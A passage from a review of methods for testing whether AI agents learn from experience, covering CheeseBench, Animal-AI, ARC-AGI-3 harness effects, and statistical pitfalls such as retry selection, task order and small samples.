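| Rodents (estimate) | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6 |
| Random actions | 38.0 |

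Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the radial arm maze, the best open-weight model succeeded in 10% of trials, rodents in an estimated 70%, and Opus 4.7 in 100%. In the shuttle box, the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 95%, but most proprietary models scored only 10 to 40%. A simple reinforcement learning program scored 100% there, so the task doesn't need much reasoning. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models were too cautious about acting early.

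### What the rodent figures can support

Bugaud estimated the rodent figures from published learning curves rather than by giving rodents these tests. This meant converting measures such as the length of a swim into a pass or a fail, and Bugaud describes the figures as "order-of-magnitude reference points". They also depend on which animals are chosen. The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while sedentary rats reached about 53%.

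The rodent figures describe animals at the end of training, whereas a model's score covers all its trials. A model that succeeded in 40% of the first half of its trials and 90% of the second half would average 65%, which is lower than a rodent's 80% even if the model had learned faster. The comparison therefore can't be used to judge how fast a model learns.

Scores also depend on how the grid is shown. Each model played every task with each of three views: a map from above, a cropped view centred on the agent, and a rough first-person view drawn in characters. The table uses the scores from whichever view worked best for each task. With the map alone, scores fall by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%, so it may not beat the rodent estimate.

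Picking each agent's best view also inflates its score by chance. If an agent's true success rate is 70% in every view and it has ten trials in each, as most of the proprietary models did, its score in its best view will average about 82%. The open-weight models typically had 50 trials per view, so their scores were inflated less. In smaller experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored from 31.1% to 46.7% with what appear to be the same settings. A lead of eight points over an estimated baseline is therefore not good evidence that a model outperforms rodents.

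When Bugaud replaced the text with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 68.0% to 43.0%, which he attributes to noisy images. Text can also make a task easier than the original. A mouse can't see the platform in the water maze, but the text grid marks it with a symbol. A program can succeed every time by finding the symbol and taking the shortest path to it, without any of the spatial learning the experiment was meant to test.

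Bugaud acknowledges most of these differences and replies that the scores describe a model together with its interface, and that the rodent figures are rough reference points. On that reading, CheeseBench is a useful test of whether an agent can find an unstated goal, but it can't rank models against animals.

### Children in a 3D laboratory

Animal-AI is a simulated 3D arena with tasks adapted from animal experiments. The player moves a ball-shaped body around walls, ramps and tunnels to collect green and yellow balls. In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 tasks, four at each of ten levels. In an earlier study, 59 children aged six to ten had played the same tasks. The models received camera images and wrote commands to move a number of steps or turn a number of degrees.

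The models completed some tasks in the first two levels, which involve reaching food and choosing between rewards. Their success fell in the third level, where obstacles block the way, and they succeeded only occasionally in the later levels, which require abilities such as remembering where a hidden object is and using tools. The children did better in every level. The models came within the children's typical range only in levels 4, 5, 9 and 10, where the models scored very low.

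Before playing, the children had watched a two-minute video about the game. Mecattaf and colleagues tried to match this by adding a worked example to the models' prompt on the first three levels. The example made no consistent difference, although GPT-4o reached the lower end of the children's range in level 3. Each model had only 12 trials per level, so that result could easily be chance.

The children had much better control because they could steer at every moment, whereas a model saw only one picture after each set of commands had finished. A model that turned 180 degrees might not see a ball it had passed halfway through the turn. The models often narrowly missed a ball and had to turn round and try again, with at most 30 sets of commands per task.

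The children could also learn from one task to the next, while the models started each task with no memory of the others. The study therefore compares performance, not speed of learning. Mecattaf and colleagues discuss all these limits and propose giving models finer control or training them to navigate first. They also conclude that the models may lack children's physical common sense, but their results don't show whether the models failed for that reason or because they steered poorly. Researchers could test this by giving each model versions of the harder tasks with the obstacle or puzzle removed and checking whether it can reach the food.

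These results are now mainly of historical interest. In the EBench trials, GPT-6-Astra directly controlled a simulated two-armed robot, which is much harder than steering a ball.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, provides a better scale because people played the same games as the models and the foundation counted their moves. It isn't an embodied benchmark. Its 135 games take place on a flat 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click on a cell, without being told the rules or the goal.

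*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with at least six levels each. The first level is easy and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones, so the games partly test compositional generalisation. To isolate that ability, researchers would also need to start some players at a late level and measure how much worse they did than players who had completed the earlier levels.

If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, the agent's score for that level is:

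Level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the first three levels can score at most 6/21, or 29%.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT 5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%. A model could score this low and still have completed some levels. The foundation stopped a run once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a level completed just before the cut-off scored 4%. An agent that completed only the first level of every six-level game, at this slow pace, would score about 0.2% overall.

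### How well people do

The foundation tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each. Participants received a fee plus $5 for every game they solved. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed all its levels. This rule is the basis for its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games.

That figure describes what a group of people can do collectively, not how an average person performs. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. In 145 of those attempts (42%), the player completed the game. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Some players may have given up early, since unsuccessful attempts across all the games lasted a median of 5.9 minutes and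 the time limit was at least 20.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned at launch that the human and machine scores use different scales. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a fairer figure, estimating that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the rules for machines. The gap at launch was still very large, but smaller than the one between 100% and less than 1%.

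The number of actions used for comparison, h, is the median among people who completed the level. On a hard level, the people who complete it are likely to be the stronger players. If four of ten people complete it, h comes from the third fastest. The foundation originally used the second-best player, but changed this in April because one lucky choice could set the standard for a level. The new rule avoids the problem in Learn2Play Bench, which compared the best person in each game with an agent's average run.

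### What the two setups change

Much of the later argument was about memory. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

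ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, using general-purpose features built by the model's developer. The table shows percentage scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
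|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the 100% for GPT-6.2 comes from its *Results* page. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that this score came from the adapter. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for the Standard harness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Other companies' models are also near the top of the results page, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

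Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Comparing scores from different setups exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a remarkable rise for models released two months apart.

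ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every developer's model alike, and because the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should succeed with it. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings available to all users of a developer's software but rejects harnesses built for the benchmark.

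The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players kept their thoughts between moves. The model still has to learn the rules by playing, since the adapter gives it no hints about the games and the model's weights stay fixed. The Standard score also tests whether the model can write notes good enough to replace its memory.

### Counting actions

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they began solving the games.

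This is strong evidence of fast learning during play, but only when speed is measured in moves, because there is no limit on how long a model can think between them. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

An action count also mixes learning with carrying out the solution. Suppose a level takes 20 actions for someone who already knows the rules. If a person completes it in 50 actions and an agent in 30, the person used 30 actions for learning and the agent used 10. The agent used 40% fewer actions in total but 67% fewer for learning. The foundation has estimates of the fewest actions each level needs, so it could directly report the number used for learning.

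Even then, the count wouldn't show how a player learned. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) introduces recordings of people thinking aloud as they play the games, matched to their actions. Researchers can compare the guesses and plans in these recordings with those in published records of models playing.

### Different senses and past experience

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a coloured picture, while models receive it as text, with 4,096 cells in every frame. The foundation argues that this doesn't limit frontier models. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University, so the model must have been able to get the information it needed. But the harness also let the model run code to search and transform past frames, which may have helped it with the difficulty of reading them as text.

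*DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with text descriptions in place of the grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games at launch, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The text versions couldn't preserve all the spatial puzzles, so some may have been easier. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the early gap came from difficulty reading the grid and reasoning about space, rather than from an inability to discover rules.

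Rewards differ as well. A laboratory rat may work for food or to avoid a shock, while a CheeseBench agent reads a number and is told to increase it. A rat that stops pressing a lever may be full, but its record will look the same as if it hadn't learned.

People also bring a lifetime of experience with objects, and many have played video games. To reduce the advantage of specific knowledge, the foundation builds its games only from basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals, and excludes words, numbers and familiar symbols. But a person's first attempt at a game still draws on years of practice at moving things around. The human baseline measures how quickly people learn with that background, so we can't use it to judge how quickly a learner without the background should improve.

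Models may have an advantage over animals because they may have read about the test. The experiments in CheeseBench appear in many textbooks and papers, and a model can tell from the prompt that it is in a behavioural experiment. A model that recognises a maze with eight arms may already know not to revisit one, whereas a rat has to learn this. Bugaud doesn't address this problem. Reversing the usual rule, for example by rewarding the agent for returning to the same arm, would be one way to check for it. An agent that learns from rewards should adapt, while one that relies on what it has read should do worse than it did under the usual rule.

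ARC-AGI-3 has better protection against this. The official scores exclude the public games, and the private ones use different mechanics. The foundation took these precautions after Gemini 3 Deep Think, on an earlier ARC test, used the benchmark's number code for colours without being told it.

Private games prevent a model from memorising solutions, but a developer could still train it on many similar games. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so the improvement by September was very sudden. Training on similar games could explain part of it, as could better general reasoning. ARC Prize considers GPT-6 Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, though not proof of general intelligence. The model also improved from episode to episode in Learn2Play Bench, where the games use words instead of coloured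 grids, so its learning is less likely to depend entirely on practice with one format.

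## Telling learning from luck

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a simulator may add random errors. The same agent can therefore fail a task once and solve it the next time without having learned anything. Several common ways of scoring repeated attempts make this variation look like improvement.

### Any attempt, every attempt and each attempt

Suppose an agent keeps no memory and has a constant 30% chance of solving a task. If p is its chance on one attempt and the attempts are independent, its chances over k attempts are:

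At least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Success every time = pᵏ

The table shows these chances in per cent.

| Attempts so far | Success on the latest attempt | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 51 | 9 |
| 3 | 30 | 66 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 30 | 76 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 30 | 83 | 0.2 |

If an agent has a 30% chance of success on every attempt and learns nothing, its chance of at least one success still rises to 83% over five attempts, which looks like a learning curve. This measure can never fall, because an early success still counts after later failures. Only the success rate on each successive attempt can show learning, and it must include tasks the agent has already solved.

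Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when someone can check the results and keep a good one, as with a computer program. A robot that breaks four plates before putting one away safely needs a stricter standard, such as requiring every attempt to succeed, which measures reliability.

A best score has the same flaw as counting any success, as the high peaks of the agents without memory in Learn2Play Bench showed.

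Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, report both first-attempt success and success within four attempts. In a test of multi-turn conversation, which is not an embodied task, GPT-5.2 without memory solved 52.8% of tasks on the first attempt and 70.1% within four. With Reflexion's notes between attempts, it solved 98.2% within four. Retrying alone therefore accounts for about 17 points of the 45-point gain from 52.8% to 98.2%.

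If the model had had the same 52.8% chance of solving every task, four independent attempts at each would have solved 95% of them. They actually solved only 70.1%, probably because the model could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. These differences between tasks also cause a problem when researchers choose which tasks to retry.

### Retrying only the failures

To test whether agents learn from mistakes, researchers often start with tasks the agent has already failed. Some of those failures were bad luck, so some retries will succeed even if the agent has learned nothing.

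Suppose there are 1,600 tasks. The agent has a 50% chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. It will fail three times in a row on about 100 of the 800 solvable tasks (0.5³ = 12.5%) and on all 800 impossible ones. That leaves 900 failed tasks. On a fourth attempt, the agent will solve about half of the 100 solvable ones, so the retry succeeds 50 times in 900, or 5.6% of the time:

(0.5 × 0.5³ × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 1) = 0.056

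The failure-only study chose its tasks this way. Its retry success rates on the WebArena tasks ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%, with some below this figure and some above it.

The rate at which retries succeed by luck depends on the mixture of tasks, which researchers don't know. If the agent's chances of success were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across tasks, a retry after three failures would succeed 20% of the time without any learning. Retries without the stored experience, the control in the repair gain, measure the rate directly if they use the same failed tasks, starting states and number of attempts. The three original failures can't serve as the control because the researchers selected tasks that the agent had failed.

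Selection can also hide learning. In the example with 1,600 tasks, the agent succeeds on 25% of first attempts. If it retries only the tasks it hasn't solved, its success rate falls to 17%, 10% and 5.6% in the next three rounds, because the easier tasks drop out. An agent that was slowly learning could show the same decline.

Choosing tasks by success has the opposite effect and can make an agent seem to forget, even if its ability hasn't changed. Suppose its chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. If we choose only the tasks it solved on all three of its first attempts, its success rate will fall from 100% on those attempts to an average of 80% on the fourth.

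### How much a few runs can show

Even with the right control, a small experiment leaves a wide range of possible success rates. In HospitalBench, for example, two of the 15 published runs completed their chore, or 13%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit such a result, using a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For small samples, a common choice is the Wilson interval, where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96:

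[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With two successes in 15, this gives about 4% to 38%. A simpler textbook formula gives −4% to 31%, which includes impossible negative rates.

The Wilson interval assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. The HospitalBench runs covered three models and three chores, so the interval of 4% to 38% doesn't describe the success rate of any one model.

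To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 40% between two conditions, researchers need about 360 independent attempts in each. Many of the transfer gains in embodied studies are smaller than ten percentage points, and the studies use fewer tasks than that.

A paired comparison can help. The agent tries each task once with its stored experience and once without, and researchers look at the tasks where the results differ. Suppose it solves 50 of 100 tasks with experience and 40 without. If these were two separate sets of tasks, the margin of error on the ten-point difference would be about 14 points. But suppose they are the same tasks, and the agent solves 38 both ways, 12 only with experience and two only without. If the experience made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would occur only 1.3% of the time.

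The same totals could also come from a much weaker result. If the agent solved 30 tasks only with experience and another 20 only without it, a split at least that uneven would occur by luck about 20% of the time. Researchers therefore need to publish the result for each task, not just the two totals.

### Episodes that share a memory

These calculations assume that one attempt doesn't affect another. An agent with a memory breaks this assumption, because every episode can affect later ones. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes in its third episode that the microwave is broken, and then avoids microwaves for the next 97. Those 97 episodes may contain 20 failures, all caused by one mistake that the agent might not make in another run.

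Even a long run provides little evidence of how well an agent usually takes notes, because it tests only one set of them. Freezing the notes before the test doesn't solve this, since every test episode then relies on the same notes. To evaluate the learning method, researchers need several runs that each start without notes, and they should treat each run as one observation.

Researchers can still use pairing at this level by running the agent with and without memory on the same tasks in the same order, taking the difference in success, and repeating the pair with a new order. The spread of these differences shows how much the gain from memory varies from run to run.

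### The order of the tasks

Task order can make an agent appear to learn when it doesn't. Suppose an agent with no memory has a 20% chance of solving each of ten hard tasks and a 60% chance of solving each of ten easy ones. If the hard tasks come first, its expected success rate triples halfway through. Shuffling the tasks for each run removes this trend on average. Running a no-memory agent on the same sequence also reveals the effect, because its scores would rise too.

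Order can also change what an agent really learns. An early success may give it a useful example, and an early failure may lead it to form a bad rule. Averaging over shuffled orders doesn't remove this effect, so researchers should report how much results vary between orders. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of interdependent tasks, varies the order, the spacing between tasks and the amount of interference, and doesn't count a fixed sequence as controlled variation of order.

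### AgentStream

In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in three shuffled orders. They took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, which covered areas including programming, web research and customer service but no embodied tasks. They combined three models with five ways of storing experience and compared each combination with the same model without memory.

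The experiments also varied how widely the agent shared its store. The agent kept a separate store for each benchmark, carried one store through the six benchmarks in turn, or used one store for a mix of tasks from all six. Each arrangement has 45 results, one for each combination of three models, five methods and three orders.

| Arrangement | Results better than no memory | Average gain, percentage points |
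|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | 34 of 45 | +1.37 |
| One store, benchmarks in turn | 28 of 45 | +0.75 |
| One store, tasks mixed | 28 of 45 | +0.90 |

The averages hide large differences between task orders. GPT-5.4 with A-Mem, a method that links notes to one another, solved 12%, 54% and 84% of the same 50 customer-service tasks in the three orders. Its average was 50%, exactly the model's score without memory. Testing only the first order would have shown a 38-point loss from adding memory, and testing only the last a 34-point gain.

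If the 50 episodes had been independent, with a 50% chance of success on each, the standard deviation between runs would have been about 7 points. The actual figure was 36, about what we would expect from runs of two independent episodes. A run of 50 episodes can therefore give a very imprecise estimate of the success rate, though this was the most extreme case in the study and many other combinations varied by only a few points.

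We can't tell how much of this swing came from the order itself, because each order ran only once in each arrangement. The AppWorld runs give an idea of how much scores vary when the order stays the same. AppWorld came first when the agent carried one store through the benchmarks, so the agent began it with an empty store, as it did with separate stores. The AppWorld tasks also came in the same order, so the two runs repeat the same experiment. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and a method that revises the harness, they scored 43.0% and 36.0% in one of the orders, so luck alone can apparently move a score by seven points.

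The comparison with no memory also has a weakness. Yan and colleagues use the same baseline scores for all three orders, so one lucky or unlucky baseline affects many results. GPT-5.4 scored 44.6% on AppWorld without memory, and all 15 of its averages with memory were lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34% on the web research tasks without memory, and all 15 of its averages with memory were higher.

Yan and colleagues conclude that weaker models can't improve from experience. That may be true, but a lucky baseline for GPT-5.4 and an unlucky one for Gemini would produce the same pattern. If the baseline were repeated as often as the other runs, it would be easier to tell whether luck explains the result.

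### PATH-Bench

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that task order can also change which agent looks best. Four agents did the same 50 tasks in two orders, with three runs of each. Clin, a system that stores causal rules, ranked first on average performance in one order and last in the other. Ranks don't show how far apart the agents scored, so small differences could account for some of the changes.

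The main experiment controls what comes before a test instead of shuffling it. Whether one task helps or interferes with another was measured by showing a model the first task as a worked example and recording the change in its success on the second. A pair counted as helping or interfering only if at least two of three models showed the same effect.

They then chose one task as a probe and repeated it throughout a sequence of about 100 other tasks. The agent first did five helpful tasks, and its next score on the probe became the reference. After that, 70% of the tasks were helpful in one version, and 70% were harmful in the other. The agent could learn from the other tasks but not from the probe, so it couldn't improve by practising the probe.

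The tests used programming and office-style tool use, not embodied tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash powered all eight agents. On the programming tasks, five of the eight fell below their reference score even when most of the intervening tasks were helpful. All eight fell below it when most were harmful, by 0.8 to 14.3 points. In a shorter experiment, five helpful tasks in a row improved every agent's next score. When helpful tasks followed harmful ones, seven of the eight recovered, so recent experience seems to matter more than the whole history. On the tool tasks, the changes were smaller and harmful histories weren't consistently worse.

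Two of the benchmark's scores can be high through luck alone:

Forgetting = average of max(0, reference score − later score)

Backward transfer = average of max(0, later score − reference score)

Forgetting counts only drops in score and backward transfer counts only gains, so chance alone can produce both. Suppose an agent always has a 50% chance of passing the probe, and each score comes from one attempt. It will go from success to failure 25% of the time and from failure to success another 25%, so on average it will show 25 points of forgetting and 25 points of backward transfer even though its ability hasn't changed. Averaging five runs before comparing the scores would reduce both figures to about 12 points.

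Backward transfer minus forgetting is the average change, in which luck tends to cancel out. After mostly harmful programming tasks, the AutoSkill agent had 7.9 points of forgetting and 7.4 of backward transfer, a net loss of 0.5 points. Yang and colleagues don't report either score for the model without memory, so we can't tell how large the scores would be when there is nothing to forget.

### Scoring before learning

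Some researchers avoid part of the selection problem by using prequential evaluation, in which they score each episode before the agent learns from it. Each new task therefore tests what the agent learned from earlier ones.

*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StepLearn, which applies the idea to individual lessons. A different team ran the failure-only study. After an informative step, a small model writes a lesson with the conditions for using it, the action to take and the expected result. The agent can use the lesson immediately, but only until the episode ends.

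For use in later episodes, the lesson has to pass a test. The software keeps a hidden copy and waits until the agent takes an action of the relevant kind in another episode. It fixes the lesson's prediction before the action, then compares it with the result. Each later episode can give a lesson at most one verdict, and the episodes that produced the lesson don't count. A lesson passes if:

supporting episodes ≥ 2, and supporting episodes / all episodes with a verdict ≥ 0.67

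This prevents an agent from confirming a lesson with the same event that suggested it. But a correct prediction doesn't show that the advice is useful. "Open the drawer, and you will see what is inside" may be right every time without helping the agent find a potato. A lesson can also pass by luck. If its predicted effect occurs half the time whatever the agent knows, it has a one in four chance of passing after two verdicts.

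Zhao and colleagues ran StepLearn for five rounds on the same 134 tasks in the text game ALFWorld. With GPT-5-mini, it succeeded on 85.1% of first attempts, compared with 68.7% for EvoTest. The first-attempt score is useful because the agent hadn't yet practised the task, though it could use lessons from earlier tasks and from earlier steps of the same episode.

StepLearn's success rate stayed between 81.3% and 85.8% across rounds and averaged 84.0%, so the agent didn't visibly improve by repeating tasks. An agent that kept nothing from one episode to the next averaged 21.6%. StepLearn's advantage of about 62 points was therefore already there in the first round.

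Some of that advantage may not come from learning. StepLearn's agent also had a scratchpad for places it had searched, and its prompt included advice on finding and placing objects. When the researchers stopped it from using new lessons within the same episode, its average fell by only 2.2 points. They didn't test the same agent with its scratchpad and prompt but no lessons at all, which would have shown how much the lessons contributed.

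The study also reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary from run to run. In a version that didn't remove unhelpful lessons, success fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth. Bad lessons may have built up, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but one bad lesson in that run could have had the same effect.

### Rounds of parallel attempts

A single attempt before each update gives a very rough estimate of how well an agent can do a task. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, had the agent make 16 parallel attempts in separate copies of the environment. All 16 used the same memory and model weights, and none could learn from the others. The agent then updated its memory, its weights or both, and made a new round of attempts at the same task before moving on to the next one.

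The success rate in the first round estimates the agent's ability before it learns from the task, and the rate in the next round estimates its ability afterwards. For a task with a 50% chance of success, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 attempts and 50 with one. The agent repeats every task, not only those it failed, so the comparison between rounds also avoids selection on failure.

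The main score uses only the first round, so it measures how much the agent learned from earlier tasks. If sᵢⱼ is 1 when attempt i at task j succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score for N tasks is:

S = (1 / N) × Σⱼ [(1 / 16) × Σᵢ sᵢⱼ]

Gain = S with learning − S without learning

Qwen3.5-9B attempted 109 tasks from four environments in five different orders. One environment was ScienceWorld, a text game in which the agent measured temperatures and melting points in a simulated laboratory, and the others involved programming, apps and databases. A version of the agent without memory or weight updates attempted the tasks in the same orders, so unlike AgentStream's, the comparison doesn't rely on one baseline.

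The best method with fixed weights added the full record of one successful attempt per task to the prompt until it was full. It raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, and success in ScienceWorld from 15.6% to 53.2%. It beat the baseline in all 20 combinations of environment and order, which is very unlikely to be luck. Adding reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, brought the average to 51.6%.

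The amount of learning still varied greatly between runs. A similar method, which dropped the oldest records when the prompt was full, scored between 24.4% and 57.1% on the same ScienceWorld tasks. The baseline stayed between 13.4% and 17.6%, so the gain ranged from 9 to 44 points. Averaging over 16 attempts makes each task's score more precise, but it can't correct for a bad memory because all 16 attempts depend on the same one.

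In each run, one random seed sets both the task order and the model's random choices. Like AgentStream, the study therefore can't separate the effect of order from other luck. Repeating each order with several seeds would separate them.

Mirtaheri and colleagues picked the best of 14 methods after seeing the results, which tends to favour a lucky one. This matters little for the 20-point gain over the baseline but a lot for the ranking at the top, where the best two methods scored 51.6% and 50.3%. New runs would give a fairer estimate of the winner's score.

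The gains may also reflect fairly narrow learning. The 21 app tasks come from seven templates with three variants each, so a later task may closely resemble one the agent has already solved. And the agent got at least 32 attempts at every task, 16 at a time, which would be impractical in a real kitchen.

### The smallest experiment that would show learning

A convincing experiment needs at least three arms, meaning groups of runs that differ only in what the agent has stored:

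- **Own experience:** The agent works through a set of learning tasks and updates its store, which researchers then freeze.
- **No experience:** The same agent, with the same prompt and tools, starts the test with an empty store.
- **Unrelated experience:** The store is about as long as in the first arm, but comes from tasks with the same commands and different content.

In all three arms, the agent retries the failed learning tasks and attempts held-out tasks for the first time, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback. The repair gain is how much better the agent does on the retries with its own experience than with no experience, and the transfer gain is the same difference on the held-out tasks.

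*PAST-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, compares matched runs with and without retained experience. It warns that a real gain on later tasks may not come from the memory system credited with it.

Huang and colleagues did not include a control arm with unrelated experience in EmbodiedCLBench. Such an arm shows whether any extra text would have helped. In the grid world of Park and colleagues, adding one sentence about exploring helped GPT-4.1.

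Each repetition should rerun all three arms with a new task order and build new stores. If memory made no difference, six repetitions would all favour the same arm in a paired comparison only 3.1% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), but five would do so 6.3% of the time. A test that counts only which arm did better therefore needs at least six repetitions to meet the usual 5% standard.

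## Telling the model's ability from its harness, interface and prior knowledge

An experiment with all three arms can show that stored experience helped an agent, but the score still belongs to the whole system. The harness alone can change it a great deal, as Learn2Play Bench and the two ARC-AGI-3 setups showed. Suppose a robot has to put a cup in a cupboard and leaves it on the counter. The cause could be any of these:

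- **Seeing:** The model mistook a wall panel for the cupboard door.
- **Planning:** It tried to put the cup away before opening the door.
- **Remembering:** It found the right cupboard and then forgot which one it was.
- **Motor control:** It chose the right movement, but the gripper closed beside the cup.
- **Interface:** The "put" command needed a name such as "cabinet_3", which the model had no way of knowing.

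To separate a model's ability from the effects of its harness, interface and prior knowledge, researchers change one part of the system and keep the rest the same. If success rises when the model gets a correct list of objects instead of a picture, perception was part of the problem. If success doesn't rise, perception may still be a problem, because a robot that misreads the scene and also can't grip the object it needs will fail with either input.

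### The same model with a better interface

*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the interface. Its agent moves a virtual gripper drawn over the camera view, checks where the gripper would end up, and only then moves the robot. In the comparison condition, the agent has the same images and controller, but every command moves the robot immediately. The table gives success with the virtual gripper on six simulated tasks, ten attempts at each.

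| Model | All six tasks (%) | T shape only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 |

Without the interface, GPT-6 Astra still succeeded 93% of the time, but the other five models did much worse than the table shows. Testing without the interface would therefore have understated what those five can do.

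The T shape comes from BuilderBench, where Opus 4.6 never worked out that the base has to turn. All six models here did, but most of them then failed because the upper blocks have to land within about 8 mm of their targets. A near-zero score on this task therefore reflected a missing idea in the earlier study but a lack of precision in this one. However, BuilderBench had been public for months, so the solution may have been in the newer models' training data.

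Hu and colleagues also gave two of the models written instructions with example positions. Success on the T shape rose from 1 in 10 attempts to 2 in 10 for Opus 4.8, and from 3 in 10 to 4 in 10 for GPT-5.6 Sol. We would expect little improvement if the models already knew what the instructions explained.

### Blaming individual actions

In *AgentRoboCritic*, GPT-6 Astra controlled robots on 12 benchmarks and stated the purpose of every action. The same model, acting as a critic, then judged whether each action had achieved its purpose and, if not, why.

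Bad grasps were the most common failure on nine of the ten benchmarks that don't focus on touch. Three in five of these happened as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too far to one side or at the wrong depth. The agent recovered from 57.7% of all failed actions, but from only about a third of its failures to line objects up.

Only 0.2% of failed actions were counted as involving the wrong object, category or order. This doesn't rule out bad planning, because an action counts as a wrong choice only if it contradicts the agent's own stated purpose. If the agent wrongly decides to fetch a fork and then fetches it, the action counts as a success.

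A quarter of the episodes with no failed actions still ended in failure, so something else must have gone wrong, such as a bad plan, a shortage of steps or a mistake by the critic. The critic initially agreed with human labels of success or failure on 79% of 400 actions.

### A maze with removable parts

Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, built a maze in which they can add or remove one kind of obstacle at a time while keeping the pictures, commands and scoring the same. The obstacles are locked doors with keys, gates with switches, decoys, and chains the agent must work through in order. The agent sees the maze from above and has to discover what each object does.

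An exact solver finds the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal from any situation, including those needed to fetch keys and open doors. This gives a score for unfinished attempts:

Progress = 1 − (actions still needed at the end / actions needed at the start)

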